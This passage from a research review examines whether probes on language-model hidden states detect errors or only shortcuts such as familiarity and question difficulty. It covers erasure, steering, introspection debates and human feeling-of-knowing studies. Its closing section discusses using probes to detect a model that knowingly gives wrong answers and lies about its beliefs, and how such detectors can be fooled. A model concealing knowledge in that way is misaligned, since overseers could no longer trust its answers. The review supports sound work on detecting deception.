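A researcher can also keep familiarity roughly constant by testing only questions that the model already answers correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question six times after three worked examples. They classed a question as known if all six attempts contained the right answer and as unknown if none did, and left out the rest. They classed errors on unknown questions as ignorance. They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

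The new prompts ranged from a plain request for factual answers to a list of questions with false answers. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B got 4 to 24 percent of known questions wrong, depending on the prompt and dataset. Even with the plain request, they got 4 to 12 percent wrong. Adding an instruction to answer factually corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors on questions the models knew the answer to, but at most about 3 percent of the errors on questions they didn't.

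The team trained a linear classifier on hidden states to separate right answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. Its accuracy was 60 to 70 percent with the false examples in the prompt and around 50 percent with the other prompts. Guessing would give 33 percent. Familiarity alone could explain the result, because a classifier that recognised every unknown question and guessed between the other two classes would be right on all of one third and half of the rest, or 67 percent.

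A better test uses only known questions, so that the classifier has to separate right answers from errors the model makes despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues' classifier did better than chance, even when they trained it with one misleading prompt and tested it with another. This is evidence that the classifier detects more than a crude split between known and unknown questions. But six correct attempts do not mean that the model knows every fact equally well, and the least secure facts may be the ones it gets wrong when the prompt changes. The right answers and errors also come from different questions, so the classifier can still use topic and difficulty to tell them apart.

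Shared difficulty probably does not explain most of these errors. For pairs of models, the overlap in known questions (the number known to both divided by the number known to either) was about 0.6 to 0.8. Among the questions both knew, the overlap in errors was only 0.1 to 0.36. However, a model's errors also changed from prompt to prompt, so some of the difference between models may be due to this instability.

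Newer models make such errors too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates, and separately asked them about the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that supports the right one. The configuration it labels Claude-low answered both factual questions correctly in 76 percent of cases, but chose the wrong candidate in 19 percent of those cases. These errors made up 61 percent of all its wrong choices. A probe that detected only missing facts would miss them.

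### Removing a feature from the hidden state

Instead of changing the questions, a researcher can remove the shortcut from the hidden state and train a probe on what is left. Belrose and colleagues developed a method for this in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. If z is a measured feature, such as the logarithm of page views, and its value is available for every question, the edited hidden state is

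h′ = h − (Cov(h, z) / Var(z)) × (z − average of z)

This subtracts from each number in the hidden state the part that a straight-line regression on z predicts. Afterwards, none of the numbers is linearly correlated with page views. The main version of LEACE does not need z for new questions, because it learns from the training data which part of the hidden state varies with z. It removes that part with the smallest possible average squared change.

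For a yes/no feature such as "famous", LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier trained on the edited states can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that a non-linear classifier may still recover the feature, and that AUROC may remain above 0.5 because LEACE makes the group averages equal but not the rankings. Suppose four famous subjects score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four obscure ones all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a random famous subject scores higher than a random obscure one 75 percent of the time.

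Erasing the feature over the whole dataset can still leave it detectable within part of the data, so the paper also imposes the condition within each stratum of the task. For a correctness probe, that would mean erasing popularity separately among the right answers and among the wrong answers.

If a new probe does as well on the edited states as on the originals, it does not depend on a linear trace of page views. It could still use non-linear traces, or traces of familiarity that page views do not measure. Training a small neural network to predict popularity from the edited states would test for non-linear traces. A fall in AUROC is also ambiguous, because right answers tend to be more common for famous subjects, so the part of the hidden state that LEACE removes may also carry information about correctness.

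### Steering and refusal

Erasure shows what a probe needs, but not what the language model uses. To find that out, a researcher has to change the hidden state while the model is running. Ferrando and colleagues did this with the directions for known and unknown entities described earlier, by adding a multiple of a direction d to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

They added it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. The multiple α was large enough to make the added vector about twice the usual size of the hidden state. As a control, they tried ten random directions.

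The unknown-entity direction made the small chat model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The known-entity direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The team had found the directions in the base model, before any chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

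Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction by editing every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state, so that none could add to that direction. This method is simpler than LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, in which the hidden states have a mean of zero and their components are uncorrelated with equal variance. Real hidden states do not generally meet these conditions, so information about familiarity may remain in other directions.

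These experiments show that the directions affect refusal, but not that the model detects wrong answers. The hidden state at a name cannot depend on later words, so it is the same regardless of the rest of the question or the model's answer. When steering makes the model refuse to discuss a famous player, its behavior changes even though there is no mistake to detect. The unknown-entity direction also weakens the attention heads that carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, so steering may change what the model can recall as well as whether it refuses. Ferrando's team cautions that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply other self-knowledge.

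Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse when it would have made an unassociated error and to keep its right answers. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of the time when it would have made an unassociated error, but only 28 percent when it would have made an associated one, about as often as when it would have been right (29.5 percent). When they trained it to refuse on associated errors instead, it still refused on only 33 percent of them.

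To show that a model detects its wrong answers, an intervention would have to keep the question the same and vary the answer. A researcher could place a right answer in the model's output in one run and a wrong answer of equal length and likelihood in another, then remove the direction that separates them. Suppose the model normally corrects the wrong answer. If it stops doing so after the removal but treats the right answer as before, the direction affects how the model handles errors, not just how it handles unfamiliar names.

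## What a successful probe says about self-knowledge

What a correctness probe shows about a model depends on which controls it has passed. The table gives the strongest claim each pattern of results supports, provided the probe and the methods it is compared with were trained on the same questions and tuned with equal care.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
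| A text-only baseline does as well as the probe | The probe predicts errors | Villuri and colleagues, free-text answers |
| The probe beats the text-only baseline but ties with a peer-state probe | Hidden states add to what the baseline gets from the text | Ashuach and colleagues, factual questions, two of three models |
| The probe beats both, but only on questions where the models disagree | There is some model-specific signal | Ashuach and colleagues, factual disagreements |
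| The probe ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question, but a text-only ranker does as well | The probe responds to the answer as well as the question, perhaps only to its wording | *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, logic questions |
| The probe does this better than a text-only ranker and a peer-state probe | The model's own states carry a signal that this answer is wrong | No clear example |
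| With the question fixed, removing the signal stops the model from correcting wrong answers and leaves right ones alone | The model uses the signal | No clear example |

The closest cases to the last two rows are Gekhman's comparison of answers and Ferrando's steering. Gekhman's comparison had no text-only ranker or peer. Ferrando's steering acted on the name in the question rather than the answer.

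### Correctness or the model's own verdict

A probe that passes the same-question test may still detect something other than correctness, such as the model's judgement of its own answer. That judgement usually agrees with the grade, so a probe trained on grades could learn to detect it instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where the judgement and the grade conflict.

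Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered math problems and questions about film actors. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, picked one right and one wrong answer, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept only the pairs for which the model gave a clear verdict on both answers. The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, before the model had read the request for a verdict.

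Lu then subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones and used the resulting direction to score answers in the other subject. In all eight tests, two per model, wrong answers that the model accepted tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected. The direction cannot reflect question difficulty, because each question contributed one right and one wrong answer.

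A simplified version of Lu's algebra shows when this happens. Suppose that being right shifts the hidden state by a vector v and being wrong shifts it by −v, while the model's acceptance of the answer shifts it by u and rejection by −u. Right answers that the model accepts then lie at v + u, and wrong answers that it rejects lie at −v − u. A probe that separates these two groups by their averages uses the direction 2(v + u). Wrong answers that the model accepts lie at u − v and right answers that it rejects lie at v − u, so the first group outscores the second by

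2(v + u) · 2(u − v) = 4(|u|² − |v|²)

This is positive whenever the verdict leaves a larger trace than correctness does. The hidden state could still contain a clear trace of correctness.

Lu's conflict cases are also, by definition, cases where the model's verdict was wrong. The model probably bases that verdict on some of the same information as any internal signal of correctness, so even a fairly good signal would tend to be wrong in these cases. The result therefore doesn't show how often a probe misleads on ordinary answers. It is also hard to reconcile with Gekhman's finding that a probe ranked answers better than the model's own judgement did, unless the hidden state holds a finer-grained version of that judgement than the model expresses in its reply.

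If Lu is right, such probes detect something about the model itself, which an estimate of difficulty does not. But they will tend to classify a wrong answer as correct if the model accepts it.

### What a null result leaves open

When a probe fails to beat a baseline, the hidden states may still contain a signal that the probe could not extract, or that lies at a layer or token it did not read. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have been too limited, although small neural networks gave them much the same results as logistic regression. Their probes read only every fifth layer and the last one, and only at the end of the question. Mrykhin and Malykh got a large gain from their trainable vectors, which suggests that an ordinary linear probe can miss much of the signal.

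Many null results are also imprecise. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, adding hidden states to a baseline that already included word counts and question difficulty raised AUROC by 0.014, with a 95 percent interval from −0.023 to 0.050. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain as large as the one over the simpler baseline without word counts.

Comparisons with a peer need a lot of data. For an own-state advantage of 0.03 to equal two standard errors, a researcher needs about 3,000 disagreement questions, assuming the tested model answers half of them correctly. If the models disagree on a fifth of all questions, the full test set needs about 15,000 questions. The required number is lower if the two probes tend to make the same mistakes, because their errors then partly cancel.

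A positive control, which could be based on Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning, would make a null result more informative. A researcher could train the tested model on paragraphs about entities that the peer knows little about, then check whether the own-state probe gains an advantage on questions about those entities. If the probe doesn't detect a difference that the researcher created, its failure to detect a natural one is weak evidence that none exists.

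### Whether an estimate of difficulty is self-knowledge

Suppose that most correctness probes do read difficulty and familiarity. Researchers disagree about whether a model with access to such estimates would have self-knowledge.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) define introspection permissively. A model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped to cause the description. The model does not need any access that others lack. On a view like this, knowing which questions one tends to miss is a real form of self-knowledge. A student who knows they are weak in organic chemistry can use that knowledge to decide when to ask for help, even if the whole class knows it too.

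Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think that a correct report caused by the state it describes is not enough for introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose a version of what philosophers call privileged access, in which introspection has to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behavior.

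Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were from the same text.

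Because the comparison is with outsiders that use no more computation than the model, a correctness probe's tie with a small text model or a peer of the same size is evidence against privileged access, but a tie with a much larger model is not. Familiarity is a borderline case. One pass through the model gives an estimate of how often a name appeared in training, whereas an outsider without a language model would have to search trillions of tokens for it. But an outsider with a similar model can get a similar estimate with the same amount of computation.

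In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model that introspects must also represent its own states as such, not merely be affected by them. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without involving any self-monitoring. Cheang found that hidden states at the subject's name are about 5 percent smaller before blind guesses, so a similar rule could print "I don't know".

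Singh and colleagues also tested two kinds of evidence for introspection in models. In the first, earlier researchers had labelled sentences according to a model's hidden states, shown the model some examples and asked it to label new sentences. Singh's team found that classifiers which saw only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model. In the second, models had to detect whether a researcher had added a vector to their hidden states. Singh's team added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported this as tampering too. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting its source.

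Both sides of this dispute should hesitate to count a probe's AUROC as self-knowledge. Even the permissive definition requires a report by the model, and the probe's score is not one. The probe also learns from the researcher's grades, as in the earlier example with two topics. A teacher who looks up a student's marks by subject can predict the student's errors, but this doesn't show that the student could predict them. Evidence for the permissive claim has to come from the model's behavior, such as hedging more on topics where it makes more mistakes. The refusals in Ferrando's study are the closest example, since the model declined to answer when a name was unfamiliar.

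It also matters whether the hidden state encodes how hard a problem is for people or how likely the model itself is to get it wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that probes recovered human difficulty considerably better than the model's own success rate. The permissive side is right that an estimate of the model's own weak spots would be useful. But people who claim that models internally know when they are wrong usually mean that the model has information an observer would otherwise lack, and the strict standard applies to that claim.

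### Human feelings of knowing

People who can't recall a name often feel that they would recognise it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, and it predicts later performance better than chance. Hart's early theory was that an internal monitor detects whether the answer is in memory, much as a computer can list its files without opening them. Later experiments suggest that people instead infer from cues whether they know the answer.

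Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each one, people quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to compute it. Their judgements depended more on how often they had seen the parts of the problem than on whether they knew its answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people study pairs of items, each made up of a cue and a target. People had a stronger feeling of knowing the target when they had seen the cue in an earlier task, although this did not improve their recall. Recall did improve when they generated the target instead of reading it, but the feeling of knowing did not change.

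In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) proposed that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind while a person searches memory for an answer, and how easily, whether or not it is right. The feeling is usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is right. It fails when a question brings a wrong answer to mind, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. In an earlier study, Koriat asked people to match English antonyms with antonyms in unrelated languages. Their feelings of knowing were positively correlated with accuracy on items where most answers were right, and negatively correlated on items where most were wrong.

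This closely resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found in language models. People think of Sydney easily because they have often read about it together with Australia, and Chicago is linked to Barack Obama in the same way. In both cases the cue is strong, so a judgement based on it will be confident and wrong.

Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, ran a human version of the peer comparison. After 168 students had each failed to answer some general-knowledge questions, they ranked those questions by their feeling of knowing and were then tested on them, for example by multiple choice. Two other rankings came from earlier groups of people, one based on the share who had recalled the answer and the other on the average feeling of knowing among those who had not. The table converts the published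 correlations into the chance that each predictor ranked a pair of questions in the right order, which is comparable to an AUROC.

| Predictor | All unanswered questions | Questions of similar difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other people who recalled the answer | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Student's own feeling of knowing | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.56 | – |

Other people's success predicted a student's performance better than the student's own feeling did, although the lead was clear only on the multiple-choice tests. When the questions were of similar difficulty, the student's own feeling was the better predictor. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions, where a model's own states had a reliable advantage only after they excluded the questions on which the models agreed. A person or a model may therefore have some private information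 even if it doesn't give better predictions than an outsider's on a full test set.

But people and models seem to differ in the last row. Students' own feelings of knowing predicted their performance better than the average feeling of others did, whereas for the models Moran and Whiting tested, the group's average confidence was usually the better predictor. The comparison is loose because Nelson's students ranked only questions they had already failed, while the models reported confidence on every question. Still, it gives some reason to think that human feelings of knowing contain more information specific to the individual than models' reported confidence does.

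Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, had 106 participants try to answer questions and predict which of the missed answers they would recognise. Observers who had watched their attempts made the same predictions, and so did judges who knew almost nothing about them. The participants predicted best and the judges worst. Both the participants and the observers seemed to rely on visible cues, such as how long someone took to give up and how plausible a wrong answer was.

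The human research therefore separates whether a judgement rests on cues from whether it is privileged, two issues that are easy to confuse in the dispute over models. A judgement can rest on cues and still be privileged if some of the cues are private. Anyone can look up how famous a name is, but how familiar it is to a particular person depends on what that person has read. Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning showed that a hidden state can also carry this individual kind of familiarity. The strict side is wrong if it dismisses every judgement based on familiarity, but the permissive side still has to show that a probe uses the model's own familiarity and not just general fame.

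The comparison with people is also limited because people have feelings of knowing without anyone first grading thousands of their answers and fitting a classifier to the results.

### Abstention, routing and confident errors

A probe that reads only a shortcut can still be useful. A system might use it for abstention (declining to answer) or for routing (passing the question to a stronger model, a search engine or a person). In the earlier example with two topics, a system that answers only questions on the easier topic raises its accuracy from 60 to 90 percent. It also withholds 150 right answers and gives 50 wrong ones, and the probe can't help identify either group.

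Using a probe to route questions works as long as the questions, the model and its error rates stay similar, so developers should retest the probe whenever the model changes or the system receives new kinds of questions. The signal doesn't have to be specific to the model for this use. If a question-only baseline does as well, it may even be the better choice, because the system can route the question before the main model processes it.

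The errors that such a system lets through are not a random sample. If the refusal rates that Cheang and colleagues measured after training LLaMA-3-8B to refuse blind guesses also held for the most popular subjects, 100 questions about those subjects would turn out like this:

| | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without refusals | 52 | 14 | 34 |
| With refusals | 37 | 10 | 6 |

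Accuracy on the questions that the model still answers rises from 52 to 69 percent. But the share of mistakes that are associated errors, which look like genuine recall, grows from 29 to 62 percent. These errors concern famous people and places, which users probably ask about often. Users may also trust the answers more because the system appears to know when to refuse. Adding associated errors to a probe's training data is not an easy fix. When Cheang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on a mixture of both types of error, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

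Models make some confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used the six-attempt test described earlier to find TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that a model knew, then asked the same questions with a different introduction. One was a child's request for help with a school project, and the other described two students taking a test, with a few spelling mistakes. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

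Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were above the threshold. About a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 for the base version of Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 for the version trained to follow instructions. The larger Gemma model's errors had probabilities as high as the smaller one's, or slightly higher.

The same questions also tended to produce confident errors with both introductions. When confidence was measured by token probability, 18 to 36 percent of the questions that produced a confident error with at least one introduction did so with both, compared with 3 to 13 percent for randomly chosen errors. Random noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the overlap may only mean that a question that makes a model confident in one setting also does so in another.

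Simhi and colleagues tested uncertainty scores, not probes on hidden states, and did not study how famous the entities were, so their result does not show that a correctness probe would miss these errors. A probe that relies on familiarity would probably miss them, since the model has shown that it knows the facts. So would a probe that follows the model's own judgment, if the model judges its wrong answer correct. A developer can check by collecting confident errors on questions whose answers the model knows and reporting the probe's AUROC on them separately. Cheang and colleagues also recommend separate reporting for associated and unassociated errors.

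### Why concealed knowledge needs stronger controls

Some researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model knows the right answer but deliberately gives a wrong one. A correctness probe cannot establish this, because its labels record only whether the answer was right. Finding the right answer in the hidden states is not enough either. *HACK* (2025) cites evidence that probes can recover correct knowledge while a model is giving a wrong answer, but the models Simhi tested also made mistakes on questions they could answer, with no apparent reason to hide anything. A detector that treated every such case as concealment would classify mistakes caused by a prompt's wording as lies.

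Familiarity is a particularly serious shortcut here. A model can conceal only what it knows, so examples of concealment come from questions it can answer. If the honest mistakes they are compared with come from questions it can't answer, a probe that detects only familiarity could separate the two groups perfectly. Both groups should therefore consist of wrong answers to questions the model has answered correctly several times before.

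The prompt can also reveal whether the model is lying. Researchers often create examples of lying by telling the model to lie, and a probe can learn to recognise that instruction. A text-only baseline given the whole prompt would expose this shortcut. A better design would compare the same wrong answer to the same question across similarly worded prompts, only some of which give the model a reason to hide what it knows. Researchers should then test the probe on a kind of motive absent from its training data.

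Lu's results suggest that a hidden state may reflect whether the model accepts its own answer, which is closer to what a lie detector needs than whether the answer is correct. But a model may also reject its answer because it was guessing, so rejection alone does not indicate concealment. The labels may also be unreliable, because Lu obtained them by asking each model whether it believed its answer, and a model that conceals what it knows may answer that question falsely too.
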